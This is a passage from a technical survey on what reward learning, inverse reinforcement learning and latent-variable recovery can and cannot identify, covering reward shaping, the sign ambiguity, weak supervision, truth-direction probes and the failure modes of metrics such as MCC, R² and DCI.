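Potential shaping matters most for what "goal" means. Suppose γ is ½ and the agent passes the coin on its way to the exit, where the episode ends. It gets 0 for arriving at the coin and 8 for going on to the exit, so its return is 0 + ½ × 8 = 4. Now let the potential Φ be 4 at the coin and 0 everywhere else. Arriving at the coin now gives ½ × 4 = 2, and going on to the exit gives 8 − 4 = 4. The return is 2 + ½ × 4, which is again 4. An agent that turned back from the coin would lose 4, so it can't increase its return by visiting the coin and turning back.

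More generally, the shaping terms cancel along a path, so the path's return changes only by −Φ of the starting state and the best policy stays the same. But the coin has no value in itself under the original reward function, while the shaped one makes reaching it look like a goal. In this framework, we can't tell from optimal behaviour whether the agent values something for its own sake or as a stage on the way to something else, even if we change the layout of the maze.

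### Which data leave which changes open

The table shows what remains open with unlimited data, except the rewards for steps that the data could never include.

| Data | Changes to the reward function that remain possible |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Policy of a noisily rational agent, noise level known | potential shaping, redistribution |
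| Error-free comparisons of path segments | at least positive scaling, at most zero-preserving monotone maps |
| Noisy comparisons of path segments | none |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | shaping with the same Φ at every start |
| Choices among lotteries over whole paths | shaping with the same Φ at every start, positive scaling |

The last row is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applied to returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that a positive affine map of the returns corresponds to exactly these two changes in the rewards.

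Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because, under the assumed noise model, the log-odds of choosing one segment over another are proportional to the difference between their returns. With a constant of proportionality of 1, a person who compares returns of 2 and 1 picks the higher one 73 percent of the time. If cubing changed the returns to 8 and 1, the person would pick the higher one 99.9 percent of the time. The frequency of mistakes therefore reveals the size of the gap, which error-free answers cannot reveal. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data, and that it would not hold for many other kinds of noise. In a real data set, I would not rely on a spacing inferred only from people's mistakes.

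Depending on the environment, error-free comparisons may determine everything but the unit, or little more than the order. Comparing a single step with an empty segment, whose return is zero, shows whether the step's reward is positive or negative, so zero stays fixed. Comparing longer segments works like conjoint measurement. For example, comparing our two three-step paths rules out cubing.

The next table shows which uses tolerate each change.

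| Use | Potential shaping | Redistribution | Positive scaling | Zero-preserving monotone map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an optimal policy in the same environment | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Finding an optimal policy when outcome probabilities change | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| Predicting a noisily rational agent, noise level known | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Choosing among lotteries over whole paths | safe if Φ is the same at every start | unsafe | safe | unsafe |

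Most of these data sources are enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment, though error-free comparisons are not, as we saw earlier. This helps with training an agent much more than with describing its goal. If two reward functions are each known only up to positive scaling, we also can't add them to represent an agent with both goals, because we don't know their relative weight.

### How large the error can be

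Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and all these guarantees assume that we know how the agent's behaviour depends on its reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) extend the catalogue to cases where this assumption is wrong. For optimal agents and two kinds of noisily rational agents, they derive exactly how far the observed policy may depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

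Two departures they mention are that people often avoid risk and often discount the future at a rate that isn't constant. An analyst who took the risk-averse agent in our example for a maximizer of expected reward would infer 0.63 for the coin instead of 0.4, and more data would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong value.

Skalse and Abate also point out that a method can infer the wrong preferences and still succeed at imitating someone, but not at understanding an agent's motives. They cite earlier work by Cao and colleagues, who found that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity when the reward does not depend on where a step leads. When the reward can depend on where a step leads, ambiguities that were hidden in the simpler setting return.

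Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test of Skalse and colleagues is qualitative. It gives the same result whether the remaining reward functions disagree slightly or completely, and it can be hard to apply. They define a loss for each decision under each reward function in the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the data. They then choose the decision whose worst loss over the set is smallest, whereas most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as true. They call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for that use.

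Suppose we must choose outright between a sure coin and an even chance of the exit, with the worst outcome valued at 0 and the best at 1. If we know only the order, the coin's value could be almost anything between 0 and 1, so either choice could fall short of the better one by up to 0.5. Now suppose the agent has preferred a sure coin to a 30 percent chance of the exit, and a 60 percent chance to a sure coin. The coin's value must then lie between 0.3 and 0.6, so choosing the coin could fall short by up to 0.2, and choosing the gamble by at most 0.1. The qualitative test fails in both cases because each option is better for some of the remaining values, but the possible shortfall is smaller in the second case.

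The loss of 0.1 means a tenth of the gap between the worst and best outcomes, so it is meaningful only once we have fixed those two points. When the task is to output a reward function, the method also does not guarantee one that we can attribute to the agent, because the reward function with the smallest worst-case error may contradict the data.

### Maximizing a reward or minimizing its negative

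So far we have assumed that we know which end of v is better. The agent's choices show this only if it chooses what it values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops the assumption that it does. The paper splits an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes, and observers see only the policy p(R).

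For any planner p, define the negated planner −p as the one that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

If the coin is worth 2 and the exit 3, an agent that picks the highest reward goes to the exit. So does an agent that picks the *lowest* reward when the coin is worth −2 and the exit −3. The two agents make the same choices in every gamble and every trade-off, in every maze. An interval scale doesn't distinguish them, because requiring its multiplier α to be positive already assumes that the agent prefers higher utility. Every scaling in the catalogue of Skalse and colleagues is positive for the same reason.

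Other pairs besides the negated one also fit the observed policy. Any reward function fits when paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy. Another pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, which makes the agent perfectly rational by definition.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) adds little more than two minus signs, so the two pairs have nearly the same length in any reasonable programming language. The pair that rewards whatever the agent does is among the simplest, because every pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, and a short program can build this one from the policy. They also argue, as a conjecture, that the pair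 people would consider correct is more complex, since it has to specify the agent's biases in detail. The result about the sign doesn't depend on this conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own reply is to make assumptions about the planner. If we assume that the agent usually picks whichever of two options it values more, we can rule out the planner that seeks the lowest reward. They call such assumptions normative because no observation of behaviour can establish them. They also note that people must share some of these assumptions, or they wouldn't agree as often as they do about what others want.

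This reply seems right for an agent that is consistently competent. If it either always pursues its reward or always works against it, knowing what it values in one choice settles the sign everywhere. But a planner may be competent in some situations and not in others. Suppose the maze agent heads for the exit early in the game but turns back when time is short. It may want to stay in the maze at that point, or it may be panicking. Knowing that it wanted the exit early on doesn't tell us which, so we need an assumption about how the planner behaves under time pressure. We could try to learn the planner from data first, but Skalse and Abate report that an attempt to do so met significant practical difficulties.

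For some purposes the sign is only a convention. Engineers describe the same controller as maximizing a reward or minimizing a cost, and both descriptions predict the same behaviour. The sign matters when someone separates the reward from its planner. If we give R from our first pair to a more capable planner that seeks high rewards, the new agent reaches the exit more reliably. If we give that planner −R from the second pair instead, the agent avoids both the coin and the exit.

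## Removing the remaining ambiguity with labels, anchors and weak supervision

No observation of behaviour could settle the sign of a reward function, so we needed an assumption about the planner. Resolving the other ambiguities also takes information from outside the data, but an ordinary fact is often enough, such as where the agent stood in a few recordings. The equivalence class determines how many facts we need and what kind.

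### The price of each class

Suppose we have recovered five variables up to order and sign. We can assign their names to the coordinates in 5! = 120 ways, each with 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, which makes 3,840 possibilities. Identifying the correct one takes log₂ 3,840, or about 12 bits, which is twelve well-chosen yes-or-no questions. If we only want the coin variable, there are ten candidates (five coordinates with two signs each), and four questions are enough.

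An unknown scale takes more labels to resolve, because an increasing function can bend anywhere. Suppose a coordinate rises with closeness to the coin, and two labelled recordings show that it is 1 at a closeness of 1 and 64 at a closeness of 4. If another recording has a coordinate of 8, we know only that its closeness is between 1 and 4. It is 2 if the coordinate is the cube of closeness, and about 1.3 if the coordinate follows a straight line between the labelled points. To place every recording within one unit on a scale from 0 to 10, we need labels at all eleven whole numbers.

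An affine map in d dimensions has d² unknown numbers in its matrix and d in its constant. A recording whose true state we know supplies d equations, so d + 1 such recordings determine the map. They must be in general position, which in three dimensions means that the four points don't all lie in one plane. The affine code in our table of equivalence classes was (c + e, c − e, c + t + 1). These four recordings are enough to undo it:

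| True state (c, e, t) | Recovered numbers |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 2) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 1) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |

The top row gives the constant, and subtracting it from the other rows gives the columns of the matrix. Inverting the map turns the recovered numbers (7, −3, 4) back into the state from our running example, (2, 5, 1). If the coin had been at the exit in every labelled recording, the points would have lain in the plane c = e and the labels would not have determined the map.

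To recover only closeness to the coin, we still need d + 1 recordings, but we only have to label each one with that closeness. For a thousand-dimensional embedding, we need about a thousand labelled texts even without noise. With fewer texts, many different probes fit the labels perfectly.

No comparable number of labels is enough to separate the variables in a block, because they may be mixed in any invertible way. Labelling every whole-number combination of two variables from 0 to 10 would take 121 recordings, and we would still have to assume that the map is smooth between those points. Alternatively, we could use the kind of pair discussed earlier for blocks, in which one variable changes and the other stays the same. If the variables never vary separately, neither method can separate them, because the necessary recordings don't exist.

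### Names from a few labelled recordings

Since we can't put well-chosen questions to a model in practice, we can look up the agent's true closeness to the coin in n recordings, rank the recordings by it, and search for a coordinate whose values put them in the same or reverse order. An unrelated coordinate does this by chance with probability 2/n!, or 1 in 60 for five recordings. With four other coordinates, the risk of a false match is at most about 7 percent, and it falls below 0.2 percent if we label seven recordings.

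This calculation assumes exact labels, clean separation and variables that are independent of each other. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, allow for noisy labels and some correlation between variables. They start from an elementwise recovery and regress each named concept on all the recovered variables, with a penalty that pushes all the coefficients of some variables to zero. The method gives the concept's name to the variable with the largest coefficients. If two concepts have the same best variable, it chooses the best one-to-one matching overall. The regression also estimates the unknown scale, using p fixed functions of each variable.

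Their guarantee for this linear version holds if the number of labelled examples n satisfies

n ≥ 64κ²σ² · (p + √(8p log(d/δ)) + 8 log(d/δ)) / E²

where σ is the noise in the labels, d the number of variables, δ the permitted chance of a wrong result, E the required accuracy of the coefficients, and κ a constant that grows with the correlation between variables. The number of variables appears only inside a logarithm. With p = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from 5 variables to 500 roughly doubles the number of labels.

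Even with p = 1, the theorem requires that no two recovered variables have a correlation above 1/14 (about 0.07), which few real concepts would satisfy. In simulations the method kept working at much higher correlations, so this limit is probably stricter than necessary.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested the method on variables recovered by existing techniques. The table gives the share of variables that the linear-scale version of the method named incorrectly. The simulated series has ten variables, so random naming would get 90 percent wrong. Like the iVAE, DMS-VAE and CITRIS-VAE are autoencoders designed to separate latent variables.

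| Data and recovery method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated series, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Simulated series, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% |
| Rendered images, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% |
| Rendered images, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The quality of the recovery mattered more than the dimension. With 10,000 labels, the method matched every iVAE variable in the simulated series correctly, but on average a matched variable explained only 28 percent of the variance of its concept. For DMS-VAE the figure was 77 percent. A correct match therefore means only that no other variable fits the concept better.

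### Anchors

An anchor observation is a recorded quantity that depends on only one latent variable. Suppose the coin contains a sensor whose signal gets stronger as the agent approaches and responds to nothing else. Every recording then includes a noisy label for closeness to the coin, without manual labeling. Under elementwise recovery, the coordinate that predicts the signal is the one for closeness to the coin, and because the signal strengthens as the agent approaches, it also shows which way the coordinate increases. Under linear recovery, we can regress the signal on all the coordinates to find the direction in latent space that represents closeness to the coin.

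We have to know that an anchor depends on a single variable, and which variable that is. If we know only that it depends on a single variable, we can separate that variable from the rest but can't tell which one it is. If we assume the sensor depends only on the coin but it also responds to the exit, the regression returns a mixture of the two. Extra recordings only make the estimate of that mixture more precise.

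Labels can also separate latent variables without describing any of them individually. Ahuja and colleagues consider several prediction tasks, such as predicting the agent's final score or its number of collisions, in which each label is a weighted sum of the latent variables plus noise. Suppose there are as many tasks as variables, no task is redundant, and the variables are independent and non-Gaussian. Then a network recovers the variables up to order and scale if it predicts all the labels as well as possible and its last-layer coordinates are independent. These labels alone don't tell us which coordinate represents which variable. But if we know that one task depends only on the coin, its label is an anchor, and the network's weights for that task show which coordinate represents the coin.

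### Pairs that differ in a few factors

Finding two similar observations is often easier than labeling either of them. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others, without recording which. If the set of shared factors varies enough from pair to pair, the overlaps between these sets isolate each factor. This is the same principle as block recovery from several views, applied until every block contains one factor.

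Such pairs don't supply the factors' names, but some other kinds of pair do. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies three kinds of weak supervision: labels for some of the factors, pairs that match in a chosen factor, and pairs ranked by a chosen factor. If someone marks which of two maze recordings shows the agent closer to the coin, that mark supplies both the factor's name, closeness to the coin, and its direction.

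Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply unlabelled pairs to text. They assume that an embedding is a matrix times a list of concept values. The list may be longer than the embedding, which would normally rule out even linear recovery. But subtracting one embedding in a pair from the other cancels every concept that stayed the same, so the embedding needs only as many dimensions as there are concepts that sometimes change.

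The autoencoder translates each difference into a list of concept shifts and back again, both times with an affine map. It has to reconstruct the difference while keeping the average number of nonzero shifts below a limit. (Liu and colleagues also relied on sparsity, but they assumed that few concepts are active in a text, whereas here few concepts *change* between two texts.)

Without the limit on the average number of nonzero shifts per pair, perfect reconstruction determines the shifts only up to an invertible matrix. To undo that matrix directly, we would need, for each concept, pairs that differ only in that concept, but the limit makes these unnecessary. Suppose some pairs change only the sentiment of a text and others only its topic, so that the true list has one nonzero shift per pair. An alternative list consisting of sentiment plus topic and sentiment minus topic has two nonzero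 shifts in every pair, which exceeds the limit. Any mixing of concepts raises the average count, so only their order and scale remain undetermined.

As with the pairs of maze recordings, the guarantee requires that for any two concepts, each sometimes changes while the other stays the same, though other concepts may change at the same time. The sizes of the shifts must also vary continuously, and the analyst must know how many concepts ever change and how many change on average.

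Suppose that sentiment and topic always shift together, as Joshi and colleagues warn in their position paper. The true list then has two nonzero shifts in every pair, and so does the rival list, except in the rare case where a sum or difference is exactly zero, so the limit no longer distinguishes the two lists. If the two shifts are always equal, a single "sentiment and topic" number reconstructs every difference, and the sparsest solution merges the two concepts.

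The experiments used embeddings from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The scores below are mean correlation coefficients (MCC), the average absolute correlation between true and recovered variables after the best one-to-one matching. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs each embedding, rather than a difference, from a few learned features. The first four data sets consist of word pairs. The linear probe was trained on labels.

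| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender changes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, both may change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
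| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies labelled by gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The method did best on the word pairs, where its designers controlled what changed. The supervised probe scored higher than the method on all four real data sets, and for refusal the method's lead over ordinary sparse autoencoders was smaller than the variation between runs. Joshi and colleagues don't claim that their method is better in general, and they call for larger tests on real data.

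They suggest that in practice any two prompts in a data set can form a pair. Two prompts may well share a language, but they rarely match exactly in a graded concept such as politeness, and the theorem requires exact matches. The experiments also allowed as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions, which the theorem doesn't cover. In a separate test, allowing more concepts than the true number substantially lowered the MCC.

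The learned directions still have to be named using other information. For the biographies, Joshi and colleagues identified the gender direction by checking which learned direction correlated best with the gender labels. They also suggest adding each direction to an embedding in turn and reading the text the model generates. This can work when a reader can recognize the concept's effects, such as a change of language.

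### Unique coordinates without names

Freezing the priors of several environments, as Xi and Bloem-Reddy propose, makes even the order and signs of the recovered variables agree between laboratories. Suppose closeness to the coin and closeness to the exit are independent Gaussians with variance one, and three levels of the game differ only in the means. If each laboratory learns the means, any rotation of the recovered pair (ẑ₁, ẑ₂) fits the data equally well, as we saw with the iVAE. Now suppose both laboratories agree in advance to fix the means of this pair at (0, 0) in level 0, (3, 0) in level 1 and (0, 3) in level 2.

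Any remaining change of code must map each of these three priors to itself, so it preserves the ratio of a state's density in level 1 to its density in level 0. The logarithm of that ratio is 3ẑ₁ − 4.5, so ẑ₁ is unchanged. By the same argument for levels 2 and 0, ẑ₂ is also unchanged, so only the identity remains.

Their Theorem 4.5 extends this to other exponential families. If the prior has K sufficient statistics, K + 1 suitably different frozen environments are enough, even with very flexible mixing functions. If there are too few Gaussian environments with different means, the directions in which the means never differ can still be transformed arbitrarily.

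The laboratories could equally have agreed on (0, 3) for level 1 and (3, 0) for level 2, and the model would have fit just as well with the two coordinates swapped. Freezing the priors makes the coordinates match across laboratories but doesn't establish what each one represents. We can name a coordinate if the designer gives us that information. For example, if the designer of level 1 tells us that it differs from level 0 only in having the coin nearer, we can conclude that ẑ₁ follows the coin.

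Frozen priors also fix how much two levels overlap, which is a fact about the recordings and not a convention. If the priors put the means three standard deviations apart and the true distance is two, no mixing function can fit both levels. An analyst can avoid guessing the overlap by learning the priors before freezing them. The order and signs that the first training run happened to produce then become the standard for everyone else.

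### Matching a person's concepts

Earlier, a person could pass a familiar concept's name to a recovered variable by turning a knob for the concept and watching the variable. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* calls the match that makes this possible alignment. In symbols, each recovered variable Mⱼ that we want to name must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G, N)

where G is one human concept, N is independent noise, and Mⱼ on average either always rises or always falls with G. Separation guarantees neither this consistent direction nor a further condition, that every concept in the relevant vocabulary has at least one recovered variable. Several variables may copy the same concept.

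The concepts can differ from the variables that generated the data. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people could not describe, but they understand "redness". A colour-blind observer may lack a concept for a difference that affects the image. Alignment therefore depends on the person, since a variable that a doctor can name may mean nothing to a patient.

Some concepts are also causally connected. Heating metal changes its colour, so someone who raises the temperature will see two recovered variables move. To tell the variables apart, that person has to change the colour while holding the temperature fixed. For a block of variables, alignment requires that a person can anticipate how the whole block will respond. Polar coordinates for an object's position would probably meet this requirement, but a mixture of nose shape and sky colour would not. Whether people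 can anticipate how a given mixture will respond is a psychological question, and the paper recommends user studies to answer it.

### A direction without a true end

Sometimes the missing information seems to be a single bit. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction in a network's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". A probe assigns them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes the average of

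(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term penalizes the probe for giving both statements a probability of one half. The loss is 0.01 whether the outputs are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. So if an accurate probe's outputs always add up to 1, swapping them gives another probe that fits equally well but classifies every true statement as false.

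Burns and colleagues scored each probe in whichever orientation was more accurate, which in effect takes the missing bit from the test labels. They also proposed a way to find which end of the direction means "true" without labels. "A and B" is true less often than either A or B alone, so the end where such combined statements cluster should be the false end. A few statements whose truth or falsity everyone agrees on could also settle the orientation.

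Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that arbitrary yes-or-no features of a question can minimize the same loss, which is a bigger problem than the unknown sign. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "yes" statement and 0 to the "no" statement if the question mentions the exit, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and are never uncertain, so the loss is zero whatever the true answers are. A linear probe can do this only if the activations encode the right combination, but this does happen in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues added one of two irrelevant words to each prompt at random, the probe often separated the words instead of the answers.

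So CCS lacks separation as well as orientation, and one bit isn't enough to turn its direction into a truth detector. We can still use CCS to find candidate directions, but we would have to test them on labelled statements. In their work on sparse shifts, Joshi and colleagues cite CCS as part of the evidence that language models encode concepts linearly. This is a much weaker claim than saying that CCS finds what a model believes.

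### Labels that fit two variables

Labelled statements can also mislead if the labelled concept is correlated with another one. Suppose closeness to the coin and closeness to the exit both have variance one and a correlation of 0.9. We train a linear probe on exact labels for the coin, with a penalty of 0.5 times the sum of the squared weights. The best probe gives the coin a weight of 0.48 and the exit a weight of 0.31, because splitting the weight between two correlated variables lowers the penalty.

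On recordings from the same levels, this probe has a correlation of 0.98 with closeness to the coin, so a test on held-out labels would not reveal a problem. In new levels where the coin and the exit are independent, the correlation drops to 0.84. Moving only the exit one unit closer raises the "coin" probe's output by 0.31. The supervised probe of Joshi and colleagues may have had a similar problem, since it scored 0.77 on the correlated word pairs and at least 0.86 on the other three sets.

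Fokkema and colleagues describe a model that learns the concept "cow" from photographs taken in Switzerland and comes to associate it with mountains. If every cow in the labelled photographs stands in front of a mountain, and no mountain appears without a cow, each label fits both concepts, and adding more such labels will not separate them.

Labelling every concept of interest doesn't always remove the ambiguity either. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes a model trained with full labels for shape and size on pictures of simple shapes, which were always centred. When the shapes later appeared near the corners, a classifier could predict their position better than chance from the model's shape and size variables alone. The paper calls this concept leakage and measures it by how much those variables improve predictions of something they should carry no information about.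 Aligned variables have no leakage, but accurate labels don't guarantee alignment. In this case, nothing in the training pictures penalised the model for encoding position in the shape and size variables.

Labels help when they come from recordings in which the candidate concepts take different values. If the agent is near the coin and far from the exit, one label distinguishes between the two variables, whereas a thousand labels from levels with the coin at the exit do not. But we can only choose such recordings if we already suspect that the exit might be the confounding variable. A confounding variable that nobody has thought of can pass every test that varies only the concepts on our list.

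## Scoring recovery without being misled by the metric

Researchers usually test an identifiability theorem on simulated data, where they know all the true variables because they chose them. They train an encoder and score its output against those variables on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score is supposed to show that the encoder reached the equivalence class the theorem promises. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi and colleagues, February 2026) reviews 62 conference papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA. The most common score was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and DCI in two.

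These scores test for different classes, and each can be high when recovery has failed or low when it has succeeded.

### How each score works

All three start from a set of recordings for which we know both the true variables and the recovered numbers. MCC, introduced earlier with the sparse shift autoencoders, pairs each true variable with one recovered number to maximize the total absolute correlation, then averages the pairs' correlations.

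Ordinary (Pearson) correlation reaches 1 or −1 only for a straight line, so this version of MCC tests for recovery up to order and scale. Rank (Spearman) correlation compares only how the values are ranked, so it tests for elementwise recovery in which each function always rises or always falls. Using Pearson correlation when a theorem guarantees only elementwise recovery can penalize a correct result. For example, if z is a standard Gaussian, its Pearson correlation with z³ is 3/√15, or about 0.77, because the means of z⁴ and z⁶ are 3 and 15, while its rank correlation with z³ is 1.

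R² measures how well a linear probe predicts the true variables:

1. Set aside some of the recordings, say a fifth, for testing.
2. On the rest, fit a linear regression that predicts each true variable from all the recovered numbers.
3. On the test recordings, divide the mean squared error for each variable by that variable's variance, and subtract the result from 1.
4. Average over the variables.

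The R² of a linear regression from the learned latents to the true ones tests for affine recovery. It can't distinguish latents mixed by an invertible matrix from latents that are only reordered, because the regression undoes either change. With a flexible nonlinear probe, a high R² shows only that the information is present, however it is mixed.

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The disentanglement score measures whether each recovered number is useful for predicting only one variable:

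1. Train a probe to predict each true variable, and record how important each recovered number was to each prediction. For a linear probe, the importance can be the absolute weight.
2. For each recovered number, convert its importances into shares p₁, …, p_d that add up to 1, where d is the number of true variables.
3. Compute 1 − H / log d, where H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ is the entropy of the shares. This is 1 if one variable has the whole share and 0 if all shares are equal.
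4. Average over the recovered numbers, weighting each by its total importance.

Completeness applies the same calculation to each true variable to see whether one recovered number is enough to predict it. Informativeness is the accuracy of the probe.

### One mixture, two correlations

Suppose closeness to the coin, c, and closeness to the exit, e, both have variance one, and their correlation is ρ. An encoder returns

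ẑ₁ = c + 0.5e and ẑ₂ = 0.5c + e

The covariance of c and ẑ₁ is 1 + 0.5ρ, and the variance of ẑ₁ is 1 + 0.25 + ρ. Therefore

corr(c, ẑ₁) = (1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ)

By symmetry, e and ẑ₂ have the same correlation. It is 1/√1.25, or 0.89, if c and e are independent, and 1.45/√2.15, or 0.99, if their correlation ρ is 0.9. Matching the variables the other way round gives lower correlations, 0.45 and 0.95, so the MCC is 0.89 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, although the encoder is the same.

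R² is 1 in both cases because c = (4ẑ₁ − 2ẑ₂)/3 and e = (4ẑ₂ − 2ẑ₁)/3 whatever the correlation. The disentanglement score is computed from the same weights. ẑ₁ has importance 4/3 for c and 2/3 for e, so its shares are 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy of those shares is 92 percent of the maximum, so the score is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08.

The table compares this mixture with two encoders that do separate the variables. All values assume Gaussian variables, unlimited data and a linear probe.

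| Encoder | MCC, Pearson | MCC, rank | R² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2e, −c), independent variables | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (c³, e³), independent variables | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Mixture, independent variables | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Mixture, correlation 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 |

Anyone who ranked these encoders by Pearson MCC would prefer the mixture to the cubes, which are the better basis for naming.

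The 0.99 accurately describes the data it came from. As long as the coin stays near the exit, c + 0.5e follows closeness to the coin almost perfectly. This stops when the coin and exit move apart, as it did for the probe trained on correlated labels in the last section. An MCC of exactly 1, with as many recovered numbers as variables, would rule out mixing, but 0.99 does not mean the variables are almost separated. Even when the variables are independent, an MCC of 0.95 can come from recovered numbers of the form c + 0.33e.

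Averaging can also hide a mixture. The derivation by Joshi and colleagues includes an extra variable that the encoder recovers perfectly, which raises one score from 0.89 to 0.93, while the other still rounds to 0.99. They also show that sufficiently strong negative correlations inflate the score. For our mixture, MCC is lowest, at 0.87, when the correlation is −0.5, and it approaches 1 as the correlation approaches −1 or 1.

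The problem matters more now that theorems cover correlated variables. In *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026) recover variables with arbitrary dependence up to order and scale, if the data come from sufficiently many domains that rescale the variables differently. Their worst-case count for five variables is 70 domains, though they find that far fewer often suffice. If the true variables have a correlation of 0.9, an MCC of 0.99 is weak evidence that such a method has worked, because our mixture also scores 0.99.

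### Stress tests with known answers

Joshi and colleagues argue that such errors are predictable, and sort the situations that produce them along two axes. The first is how the true variables relate to each other. They may be independent or correlated, or one may be an exact function of one or more others. In their example of an electric circuit, temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current together fix the voltage, so only two of the four measurable quantities can vary freely. The second axis covers the encoder's equivalence class, how many numbers it returns for each true variable, and whether it spreads information about one variable over several numbers.

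They trained no encoders. They drew the true variables at random and applied a known transformation to them, so that any wrong score had to come from the metric and not from poor training. Unless they state otherwise, each result uses 1,000 samples and five variables, averaged over five random seeds. They ask four things of a metric:

- **Correlation:** the score depends on the encoder and not on how correlated the true variables are.
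- **Omission:** the score is 1 if the encoder recovers every variable that can vary freely, and lower if it misses one.
- **Extra numbers:** the score does not change when an encoder uses more numbers than there are variables to represent the same thing equally well.
- **Random output:** the score is near 0 for a null encoder, whose output has nothing to do with the data.

No metric has all four properties.

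| Property | MCC, either version | R² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | no | yes | partly |
| Omission | no | partly | partly |
| Extra numbers | no | no | no |
| Random output | no | yes | partly |

When the variables were correlated, an encoder that mixed them reached an MCC as high as 0.97. The disentanglement score distinguished mixing from separation, but it fell to nearly zero even for moderate mixing. A low score could therefore mean either that the encoder preserved everything in mixed form or that it learned nothing.

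A test for omission used ten variables and an encoder that returned perfect copies of only some of them. MCC was 1.0 even when the encoder returned only one variable, because it is computed only from the matched pairs. R² fell in proportion to the share of variables returned, to about 0.1 for one out of ten.

The paper contradicts itself about DCI. Its overview reports a perfect disentanglement score when nine of ten variables are lost. A proof supports this for unlimited data, since nothing predicts a lost variable, so its importances are zero and it drops out of the weighted average. But in the detailed results for independent variables, the score declines steadily as variables are lost. The decline may occur because many tree-based probes rescale importances to add up to 1 for each predicted variable, which makes a lost variable count as much as a recovered one. Whatever the cause, a high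 disentanglement score is no evidence that an encoder has found all the variables.

An encoder can drop a variable without losing information if the variables it keeps determine the dropped one. R² and DCI both correctly stayed near 1 when the dropped variable was the cube of another. But both scores fell when it depended on two others, as voltage does on current and resistance, even though the encoder had still lost no information.

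Extra numbers affect each score differently. Suppose an encoder represents an angle by its sine and cosine. The two together determine the angle, but MCC matches it with only one of them. For encoders of this kind, MCC was about 0.85 with two numbers per variable and 0.65 with ten, although every variable remained fully recoverable. DCI went wrong in the opposite direction. For a linear mixture, its score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 numbers per variable to 0.80 with ten, although the variables were no better separated. R² collapsed when the extra numbers were nonlinear functions of several variables. (The overview calls R² robust to extra numbers, but the summary of all the tests, which the table above follows, counts it as failing.)

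### How well random numbers score

MCC picks the best match for each variable, so with enough candidates it will find a good one by chance. For a null encoder, the correlation between a true variable and any one random number has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. The largest of m such correlations is roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

and if m is much larger than the number of true variables, this is also roughly the expected MCC.

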